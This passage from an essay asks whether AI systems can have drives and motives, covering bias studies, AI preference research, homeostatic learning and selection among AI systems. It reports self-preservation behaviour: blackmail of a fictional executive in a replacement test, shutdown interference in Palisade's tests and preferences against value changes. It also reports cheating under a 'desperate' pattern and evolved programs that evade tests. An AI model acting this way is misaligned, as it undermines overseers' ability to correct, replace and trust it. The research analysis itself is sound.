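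A drive, however, can last even if it only affects behavior some of the time. A man who fears heights still has that fear while he is asleep, because he would panic if he woke up on a ledge. If a model reliably becomes "desperate" when its code keeps failing, it may have a similar lasting disposition. The experiments support this for some pressures that arise during a task, but they don't show anything as general as an animal's fear of death.

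Post-training also altered the human-like fears that the model expressed. The researchers asked both the pretrained and the finished model how it would feel if Anthropic withdrew it from service. The pretrained model, writing as the assistant, said it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished model said the prospect was unsettling if it had anything like continuous experience. More generally, post-training strengthened gloomy and reflective patterns and weakened playful and spiteful ones.

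### Human biases in language models

If models take on human ways of feeling and choosing, they should also take on human errors. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) ran 30,000 tests on 20 models for 30 biases, including framing and loss aversion. They found each bias in at least some of the models.

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they were also more inclined than people to do nothing. A second study with 490 people replicated this and found that every model except GPT-4o tended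 to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

A model might answer no when asked whether someone should report a colleague's fraud, and also answer no when asked whether she should keep quiet about it. Human participants showed no such tendency, so it probably didn't come from imitating human judgement. Marks and colleagues describe something similar in Claude Haiku 4.5, which they asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out privately that this was right, answered that it was wrong, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and doing it badly. That may be true, but an account is hard to disprove if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to the network portraying it badly.

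Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where the biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions and answers that developers had used to turn them into assistants. They trained each model on each set three times and measured 32 biases. The results grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction set, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from the instructions. A comparison of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also supported this.

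This suggests that most of the pattern is in place before a model becomes an assistant, although later training can bring it out. For example, the believability of a conclusion at first did not affect how OLMo judged invalid arguments, but it strongly affected the finished version's judgements. The experiment is weaker evidence that human text in particular is responsible, because the two main models differ in design as well as in training data. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

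Shared biases also don't establish shared motives. The capuchin monkeys seemed to dislike losses as people do, but they may only have disliked waiting for food. Likewise, a model's answers could change with the wording of a question because people's answers do in its training text, even if nothing in the model makes a loss hurt.

### Wants that helped during training

A machine can acquire goals without training on human text. Networks that started from random numbers have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go by playing and receiving rewards, with no human games to copy, so whatever they aim at did not come from imitating people.

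Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people should expect surprises from such training because natural selection also produced surprises. Selection favoured fitness, but it built creatures that enjoy sweetness and sex, and they later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training similarly favours good performance but may build a system that wants something else. The difference may not show until the system has options it didn't have in training.

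Suppose a company rewards a support chatbot whenever a customer clicks a button marked "problem solved". The chatbot could come to want solved problems, clicks, or grateful messages. As long as these occur together, each motive produces the same behaviour, so the reward can't select for the one the company intended. If the company later lets the chatbot click the button itself, a chatbot that wants clicks will stop helping customers. The CoinRun program, which ran past the coin, shows that training can produce a different goal from the intended one.

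In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who helped prove the power-seeking result, proposed a different account called shard theory. Its premise is that reward changes a learner but doesn't necessarily become what the learner wants. In their example, a toddler happens to grab a juice pouch and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens whatever in his brain led him to grab it, so he becomes more likely to reach for juice when he sees it. As he learns more about the world, he starts asking for juice and looking for it in the fridge. Pope and Turner call this learned influence on his choices a shard. Other experiences give him shards concerned with his mother, his friends or winning games, and different situations activate different shards.

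On this theory, a trained machine would probably have many partial wants rather than one overriding goal. It also might not seek reward for its own sake. An adult who knows that heroin would feel wonderful can refuse it because the things he already cares about, such as his children, would suffer. A machine with several wants might similarly reject a plan that served one of them at the expense of the rest. But having many wants wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe, since a toddler's wants depend on what happened to precede his rewards, not on what his parents hoped to teach him.

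### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Pope argues that a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison for training than evolution is. Natural selection shaped adults' desires only indirectly, by changing genes that built a brain with inborn rewards, and that brain then learned from experience. Training directly changes the network's own numbers after each batch of examples.

The ice cream example shows that natural selection failed to make people want fitness, but also that learning made them want something that had repeatedly rewarded them. Someone who has never eaten ice cream doesn't crave it. The developers of an AI system choose both its rewards and its experiences, so they have more control than selection had. But lifetime learning can also go wrong. A girl whose parents praise her for high marks may come to love learning, or she may come to want high marks and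 cheat to get them.

Animals also had no idea what fitness was, so selection could hardly have made them want it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for either, so post-training might be able to make it want these intended goals. However, the model has also learned what kinds of answers people approve of, and rewarding approved answers doesn't determine whether it will come to want honesty and helpfulness or just approval.

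Developers can also test a system and retrain it if they dislike the result. This advantage depends on the tests being informative. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed Kyle, but it often recognised the scenario as a test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company.

Evolution is therefore good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it gives little guidance on how far a language model's wants will depart from what its developers intended.

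### When a want belongs to no character

Rewards and imitation can also combine. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention. None of the characters would have to care about attention, but the system as a whole would have a lasting tendency to seek it. Marks and colleagues compare the switching mechanism to a router and expect it to be simple, with a goal that people could guess from the training.

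They also report some evidence that post-training can affect text outside the assistant's own speech. They wrote a message in which the user promised to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the assistant would work out a probability with dice, and if it landed tails, the assistant would help poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, with the rest going to other words. The result that led to the preferred task also tended to be more likely across 50 variations, while the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

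The assistant's preference has no bearing on how a coin in a user's message lands, yet it had influenced the network's prediction. The network might have a preference of its own, independent of the assistant character. Or post-training might only have taught it to avoid text that leads up to harmful text, whoever is speaking. Either way, the assistant's personality would not fully predict what the network does.

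### Whether model preferences are consistent

If models have acquired values, their choices should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The predicted chance that it chooses $x$ over $y$ is

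$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the standardised difference into a probability. If $x$ and $y$ have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, as the traveller's did among the train, the car and the plane. In the largest models, this happened in fewer than 1% of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

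Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had stronger preferences against future changes to their values, but also against gaining power by force.

GPT-4o's choices about future money also closely followed the human pattern, as did those of other large models. People's discounting usually slows down as the delay grows. Someone who values $100 due in a month at $91 would, at a constant discount rate, value $100 due in five years at about 35 cents. Under a typical formula in which discounting slows, the same person would value the five-year payment at about $14.

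Consistency over a fixed list doesn't guarantee consistency in new cases. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of the outcomes into series of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers a country with some press freedom to a new hospital should also prefer a country with more press freedom to that hospital. The researchers had the model choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether it chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

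On average, the models passed for 59.5% of the series. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% when it reasoned before answering, while a pretrained model with no assistant training scored 10.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same series, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they didn't consistently apply that ranking in other comparisons. Size helped less than reasoning did. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25.3% to 58.2% when it could reason first, which put it ahead of the full-sized model without reasoning.

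The test is strict, because one changed answer in 20 can make a whole series fail. A curve that moved in only one direction explained about 93% of the variation on average. The models' preferences were ordered, but much less consistently than the low rate of circular preferences in the earlier study suggested.

A model's preferences also vary with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall order hardly changed, and saving lives generally ranked above receiving money. But 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings.

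In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. A researcher who tested only one setting could have concluded either that the model put its values above human life or that it never did.

Trhlik and colleagues count self-preservation among the subjects on which models' preferences are least stable, but their figures are mixed. Three of the five models ranked the outcomes about an AI's own future in the same order in every setting, although those outcomes moved up and down relative to others. The researchers also can't tell whether a new setting changed what a model preferred or only its guess about what the user wanted. Similarly, a speechwriter may praise lower taxes for one client and higher taxes for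 another without changing their own views on tax.

### Borrowed preferences

One objection to all these studies is that the preferences belong to the people who wrote the training text. A novelist could rank 500 outcomes as her villain would, and very rarely contradict herself, without wanting any of them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar preferences because they learn from similar text. Ajayi and colleagues found the models least consistent about religion and personal freedom, where human writers disagree, and most consistent about saving lives and species. Models that had absorbed other people's opinions would show this pattern. Heylighen's phrase "acquired preferences" describes the models' preferences well.

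But a preference can be a motive regardless of where it came from. The monk got his belief in celibacy from his teachers, yet he lives by it. Likewise, a model's borrowed preference is a motive if it affects what the model does when nobody is asking for its opinions.

GPT-4o's high ranking of its own wellbeing hasn't passed that test. The ranking came from answers to survey questions, and nobody has shown that the model gave anything up to protect its wellbeing. Mazeika and colleagues say their findings don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. The "desperate" pattern did pass, because strengthening it changed whether a model cheated on a task, even when the model's reasoning contained no sign of desperation.

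The comparison with a novelist also fails once a model can act. A novelist can imagine her villain's threats without sending them, but a model playing a desperate assistant with access to a company's email would send its threats to Kyle.

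## Whether motives need a body that can fail

In the blackmail test, the model threatened Kyle because he was about to replace it. Heylighen thinks that things can go well or badly only for a system that has to keep itself going, and a language model doesn't have to. His theory therefore implies that replacement could not have been bad for the model, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. This is a new defense of step 4 of the argument, because it depends on what can happen to a machine now as well as on where its motives came from.

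### Systems that make themselves

A bacterium takes in food and uses it to build its own proteins and membrane, which then help it take in more food. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this continual production of one's own parts autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts autopoiesis with a factory that turns raw materials into cars but doesn't produce itself.

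If food runs out, or a poison interrupts the process for long enough, the organism dies. Heylighen calls this kind of existence precarious and thinks good and bad come from it. A river that dries up does nothing to find more water, but a thirsty animal will walk a long way to a water hole. Water is good for the animal because the animal would die without it. Even a bacterium acts on the distinction between good and bad by changing direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer.

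A language model produces answers for people but does not produce itself. Data centre staff provide the electricity and cooling it needs, and Heylighen points out that this supply plays no part in the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would simply stop. He also notes that an upsetting conversation does not change the network, which stays fixed after training. Deleting the conversation removes every trace of the upset, whereas an insult can leave a person tense for hours. He therefore says that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values.

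Dependence on other people doesn't settle the matter, though. An astronaut relies on engineers for her air and may go all day without thinking about it, but she still has a great deal to lose. Some AI systems also act on the conditions that keep them running, as several models did when they interfered with their own shutdown in Palisade's tests. Heylighen therefore has to base his case on self-production, which no current AI system comes close to.

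It is less clear why a system would need to produce itself to want something. A hunger striker may want a change in the law more than food, and she acts on this while her body struggles to stay alive. Heylighen could reply that she would want nothing without a living body, even though one of her wants now conflicts with its needs. But if the body's needs don't determine what she wants, he still has to explain why a machine without such needs couldn't have wants.

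### Machines with something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes building machines that do have such needs. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation, based on homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions within the limits needed for survival. Damasio had already argued in his work on somatic markers that bodily feelings guide human decisions.

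According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio think a robot has no need for feelings if people keep it charged and repaired. They suggest making robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts inside, and then repair it. They expect such a robot's basic goals and values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

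Heylighen doubts that a robot body would be enough, because most robots are made of hard, inert material and need only electricity from their surroundings. This objection is weaker for a soft robot that an injury could disable, although even that robot wouldn't produce its own parts. He accepts that something other than a biological organism might one day have feelings, but he thinks nobody is ready to build such a thing.

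In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a simple version of the idea in software. Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits affected its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, it could "ingest" or reject the digit it had just seen. Ingesting a digit that it read as 5 or higher raised the learning rate slightly, and ingesting a lower one reduced it. The network tested both options on recent images and ingested the digit only if doing so made it more accurate.

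The researchers made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that images of 0 might start to count as 9. When the labels never changed, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

Man and colleagues conclude that making a learner vulnerable can help it adapt. But their network was not very vulnerable. In their published algorithm, the effect on the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, so if it misreads a 9 as a 0, it gets the effect assigned to 0, not the one assigned to 9. A bad learning rate would make the network inaccurate but would never stop it running. They compared it only with networks whose learning rates were fixed or changed at random, so its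 advantage may have come from setting its learning rate sensibly, which an invulnerable network could also do.

A robot that protected itself could be dangerous to people. Man and Damasio propose empathy as a safeguard, by which they mean an unavoidable link between the robot's feelings and those of others. Knowing how people feel wouldn't be enough, since a con artist can know that and still exploit them. Even with the link, a robot that suffered whenever its owner was sad might avoid her instead of comforting her. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that vulnerable agents could come to treat others as part of themselves if they share a future and can rely on each other. That would give a robot a reason to look after people only if it needed them.

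### A drive as a control loop

A different response is that a drive is just a control loop, which engineers can build without making anything alive. The loop measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) agrees that an intelligent agent needs motivation, but denies that it has to be an organism. The intelligent agents we knew of in the past were all organisms, but this doesn't show that an intelligent agent must be one.

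Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how such a loop could guide learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead calculate it from the agent's internal state. They define drive as the distance of that state from its set point, or ideal level, and reward as the reduction in drive:

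$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

Each $h_i$ is the level of one internal quantity, such as energy or temperature, and $h_i^{*}$ is its set point. $H$ stands for all the levels together, and $K$ for the changes an event makes to them. The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises as the agent moves away from its set points.

Suppose a robot has an energy level of 6 and a set point of 10, so the distance between them is 4. If $n$ and $m$ are equal, the robot's drive equals this distance. A meal that adds 2 units reduces the drive to 2, so the reward is $4-2=2$. If $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive is the square of the distance, and the same meal gives a reward of $16-4=12$.

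| Energy before a meal worth 2 units | Reward when drive is the distance | Reward when drive is the distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 36 − 16 = 20 |
| 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 10 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

With the squared version, a hungrier robot gets more reward from the same meal, as a hungrier animal does. Both versions penalize a robot for eating when it is already full.

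The squared version also produces loss aversion. At an energy level of 6, gaining 2 units gives a reward of 12, but losing 2 units gives a penalty of $36-16=20$. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that agents with a drive of this general shape avoid both losses and risks. A machine could therefore share a human bias without learning it from human text.

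Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without that condition, straying from a set point and then returning need not lower the total reward. Suppose two robots both start at an energy level of 6 and measure drive by simple distance. One eats 4 units at once and gets a reward of 4. The other first lets its energy fall to 2, for a reward of $-4$, and then eats 8 units, for a reward of 8. Its total is also 4, although it came much closer to running out. If each step counts for only 90% as much as the one before, the second robot's total falls to $-4+0.9\cdot 8=3.2$, so eating at once is better.

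An agent that learns from such rewards can also act before anything has gone wrong. In an older experiment, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The injections lowered their temperature less and less over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same. *A Matter of Time* (2026) notes that a system can recover from disturbances without anticipating them, as a simple thermostat does when it turns on the heating only after a room has cooled.

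According to Yoshida and colleagues, researchers have since used the method with camera images, simulated bodies and real robots. In one simulation, the agent learned to move its whole body to reach food, although nobody rewarded movement. The theory avoids Clark Hull's mistake of trying to derive curiosity from bodily needs, since designers can add a separate reward for exploring.

These agents have drives in the ordinary sense, but they have no evolutionary history and have learned nothing from human writing. A mind that did not evolve can therefore have something like hunger, although in these cases a designer put it there.

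### Controllers in a virtual Petri dish

Shkolnikov (2026) asks in *Artificial Id* whether a simple drive could appear without a designer specifying its target or reward. He takes the name "id" from Freud but uses it only for a part of an AI system that determines whether the system continues, stops or changes what it is doing.

His simulated bacterium moved around a dish with two sources, one of which held food. A weak automatic push steered it towards an estimate of the food's position, and a controller added a second push. In the worlds where sensing mattered, the controller had only 20 adjustable numbers connecting what it sensed to how it moved, so it was far too small to reason.

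Each controller ran the body for a limited time, measured by a clock that ticked twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's time ran out, the program picked one of the surviving controllers at random, copied it with small changes and put the copy in charge of the same body. The program never instructed controllers to approach food, rewarded them for doing so or gave them information about how much time they had left. But controllers that stayed near food lasted longer, so they had more chances to be copied.

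In the first world, the successful controllers did not use their senses. They pushed steadily backwards, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the food area. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to learn to steer. He then built a second world in which the food moved but the estimate of its position stayed out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well.

| Controllers in the second world | Share of time near food |
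|---|---|
| At the start, before selection | 3.4% |
| Best constant push, with no sensing | 40.5% |
| Steering rule written by hand | 67.4% |
| After selection, in three separate runs | 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% |

In a third world, he reversed the signal that showed whether food was to the left or right. Controllers from populations that could no longer change steered away from food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that kept changing recovered to more than 40.5% in all three runs.

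The experiment is evidence that food-seeking can arise without anyone programming it as a goal. It doesn't show that goals can arise without any outside standard, because Shkolnikov built a world in which being near food kept controllers going, and he acknowledges that this acted as a measure of fitness for the population. He also ran each condition only three times.

He proposes joining a much larger drive of this kind to a language model. The drive would influence what the system keeps pursuing, and the model would work out how to pursue it. He did not test this combination, the safeguards he proposes for it, or whether a drive would carry over from one task to the next. The changes happened only between controllers, so no single controller learned to preserve itself.

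### Regulating a number or having something at stake

Keramati and Gutkin's agent measures its energy, but its designer could let it keep running after the number reaches zero. Shkolnikov's controllers did run out of time, but could not measure how much was left. People who disagree about whether machines can have drives often disagree about which of these features matters.

Two robots could run the same software, which sends them to a charging point whenever a stored number gets low. In one, the number measures its remaining battery charge, and the robot will stop for good if the battery runs out. The other gets its power through a cable, and its number is only a counter that falls with time and resets at the charging point. Both robots behave the same way. On the functional view both have a drive, but anyone who thinks a drive requires something to be at stake will say that the robot with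 the cable only acts as if it has one.

Man and colleagues make this complaint about earlier "homeostatic" machines, which they say merely kept arbitrary values within a set range. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) offers a stricter definition of vulnerability, in which a system's condition affects its ability to maintain itself. The robot with the battery would meet this definition if its motors weakened as the charge fell, making the charging point harder to reach. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) would also count a battery, as long as the robot couldn't opt out of needing it and the charge affected whether the robot kept working. Heylighen asks for more than either paper, requiring a system to produce its own parts, which the robot still wouldn't do.

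Another objection is that an engineer chose the robot's target. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between whether an agent can tell if it is succeeding and whether its standard of success comes from itself. But people don't choose their ideal body temperature either. If a standard comes from the agent when it follows from what the agent needs to continue, the battery-powered robot qualifies. An engineer who set its target charge too low would have made a mistake, because the charge the robot needs to keep running doesn't depend on the number she chose.

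Human breathing suggests that the strength of a drive need not match the danger to the body. The urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide in the blood, and much less to a lack of oxygen. Breathing pure nitrogen is deadly, but a person can pass out without ever feeling short of breath, because the body still gets rid of carbon dioxide normally. Someone who breathes air with a lot of added carbon dioxide may feel desperate to escape even when there is plenty of oxygen.

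This favours the functional view of what moves an agent at a given moment. The urge to breathe evolved because suffocation is dangerous, but the body's response to a signal is what moves the person. An engineer could give a machine a similar signal without putting it in danger.

Real danger doesn't guarantee an effective drive either. The OpenLife agents of Masumori and colleagues would stop permanently if they spent all their money. Early in the experiment, an alarm woke them every five minutes, and they used up most of their daily budget waking and going back to sleep, so the researchers had to lengthen the interval. Shkolnikov's controllers also began with their running time at stake, but they spent little time near food until selection had removed most of those that wandered off.

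### What tests of behaviour can settle

Researchers can test whether a machine has a drive in the functional sense. They could move a robot's charging point, or reverse its steering as Shkolnikov reversed his signal, and see whether it finds a new way to recharge. They could also offer it a large reward for a task that would leave it short of power, and check whether it becomes less willing to accept as its charge falls. With a language model, they could remove every mention of shutdown or money from the text it reads. If a real shortage then doesn't change its behavior, its earlier signs of concern about running out were probably a response to those words.

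Comparing the two robots could also show whether vulnerability makes a practical difference. If weakening motors led the robot with the battery to recharge earlier or plan further ahead, that would support Man and Damasio's claim that vulnerable machines work better. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the other robot a counter that weakened its motors in the same way. If both robots then behaved alike, their weakening motors would be enough to explain the improvement, without a threat to their existence.

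None of these tests could show whether running out of power would be bad for the robot itself. Seth distinguishes simulating something from bringing it about. A computer that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. He thinks intelligence is broadly like chess, because it is a matter of what a system does, while consciousness may be more like the storm. He argues that feelings of good and bad are closely connected with how the brain keeps a living body within safe limits. But he presents this as an argument about consciousness, not about everything a mind does, and he allows that living systems need not be based on carbon.

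A motive is like chess in this respect. If the robot reliably seeks power, gives up other things to get it and finds new ways when the old ones fail, it has a motive to recharge. Whether a low battery also matters to the robot, as suffocation matters to a person, depends on which theory of feeling is right. We can predict what the robot will do if someone blocks its last charging point without knowing which theory is right, but we need to know to decide whether it would be cruel to leave the robot without power.

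## Whether competition among AI systems would give them survival drives

Selection alone led Shkolnikov's controllers to stay near food. If something similar happened to AI systems in the wider world, step 3 of the argument would no longer be true, because machines would have their own selection history. That history might give them drives, as selection gave our ancestors theirs.

### Lewontin's three conditions

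In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in fitness), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates (inheritance). None of the conditions requires genes or bodies, so software can meet them too.

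Suppose 200 offices each use an AI assistant. Half of the assistants store the office's records in a format that any program can read. The other half use a format that only they can read, so they are harder to replace. Each month, 20% of the offices with the first kind and 10% of those with the second replace their assistant with a copy of one from a randomly chosen office that kept its own. The hard-to-replace kind grows from 50% of assistants to 80% after one year and 94% after two, even though no office wants this and no assistant is trying to stay.

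The geneticist George Price found an equation that covers any change of this sort:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, which is 1 for an assistant that is hard to replace and 0 for one that isn't. Fitness, $w$, is the number of assistants that each one leaves at the end of the month, counting itself if it is still in use, and $\bar w$ is average fitness. The covariance measures how the trait and fitness vary together. It is nonzero only if the assistants differ in both, which are Lewontin's first two conditions. The other term measures how copies differ from their originals, and it is zero here because the copies are perfect. In the first month, fitness is 1.059 for hard-to-replace assistants and 0.941 for the others, so the hard-to-replace share rises by $0.5\cdot 0.5\cdot(1.059-0.941)\approx 0.03$, or 3 percentage points.

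### The case that AI development already qualifies

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users will adapt AI agents to different jobs, so there will be many kinds. Developers build new systems out of old ones, and even when they train a network from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Users then adopt some systems and drop others. Hendrycks adds that many generations of software could pass in the time a person takes to grow up.

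He expects the result to be selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs bears them no malice, but their mother is then ready to mate sooner, so his genes spread. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes make more money for its owner. An agent that pleads with people not to turn it off may survive longer because they feel sorry for it, even if it feels nothing.

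Well-meaning developers could refuse to build such agents, but Hendrycks thinks less careful rivals would then take their customers. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing natural selection from the decisions of managers, who mostly choose whatever keeps their companies competitive. But he accepts that companies and governments could weaken these pressures by cooperating.

Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes his prediction easier to defend but less informative about motives. He applies the word even to a system that takes over someone's job without knowing what a human is. By that standard, the mechanical looms that put hand weavers out of work would also be selfish. The spread of systems that are selfish in this sense wouldn't show that any of them had a survival drive.

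### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding also meets them. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of "natural selection". In their view, he shows that AI systems undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts traits that are typical of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive.

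To describe the difference, they borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that selection comes in degrees. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy themselves. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits and not on luck. Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which AI systems differ from wild animals:

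| | Wild rabbits | Pedigree dogs | Current AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly engineers' ideas |
| Source of inherited traits | Two parents | Two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Control of copying | None from outside | Breeders | Mostly companies |
| What brings success | Surviving and mating | Pleasing breeders | Pleasing companies, customers and regulators |

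Some think selection weakens when ideas pass freely between competing lines of descent. Bacteria give reason to doubt this, because they pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, which helps resistance spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possible equivalent, in which a language model predicts what it needs in order to replicate and finds existing code that does it. Such borrowing would make lines of descent harder to trace, but it could also make a harmful trait spread faster.

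The difference in who does the choosing matters more. Drexler also compared AI development to breeding, but the comparison gives a good reason to expect docility only if the breeders want it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that some breeders have deliberately produced vicious dogs, and that an army could similarly select AI systems for lethality.

They also deny that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures became public and lawsuits helped bankrupt it. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but an office may not notice that it can't move its records to another AI assistant until it tries to switch, and people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may never consider it a fault.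 We can expect customers' choices to make AI systems safer only where customers can see the danger and care about it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich would expect them to have animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off.

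### Programs that evolved inside a computer

Biologists have run small versions of that situation for decades. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray designed around 1990. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves, and he gave them no task. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. When memory filled up, the system deleted old and faulty programs.

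His first program had 80 instructions. Shorter versions soon spread because they took less time to copy. Then programs of about 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' instead. These parasites spread until resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Later, some programs could reproduce only by cooperating, and cheats evolved that exploited them.

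Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can arise from copying and competition alone. But a parasite with 45 instructions has no drive to survive. It carries out its instructions in order and doesn't look for another way to copy itself if the usual one fails.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, gives researchers more control. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a standard experiment that starts with one program of 100 instructions on a grid with room for 3,600 programs. About 15 of the instructions handle copying. The other 85 do nothing at first, but they can mutate into something useful. Each new program replaces whatever is in one of the eight squares around its parent. Programs pick up 0.85 mutations per generation on average, so if mutations occur independently, about 43% of offspring are exact copies ($e^{-0.85}\approx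 0.43$). A run lasts about 10,000 generations.

*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the researchers can also reward programs with extra processor time for tasks such as adding two numbers. Programs that do the rewarded tasks copy themselves faster and take over the grid. Rewarding a different task changes which programs spread, much as dog breeders get different dogs by choosing which puppies to breed.

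This control can fail, however. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and his colleagues, describes how Ofria tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he tested the new program in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs. After Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test by luck.

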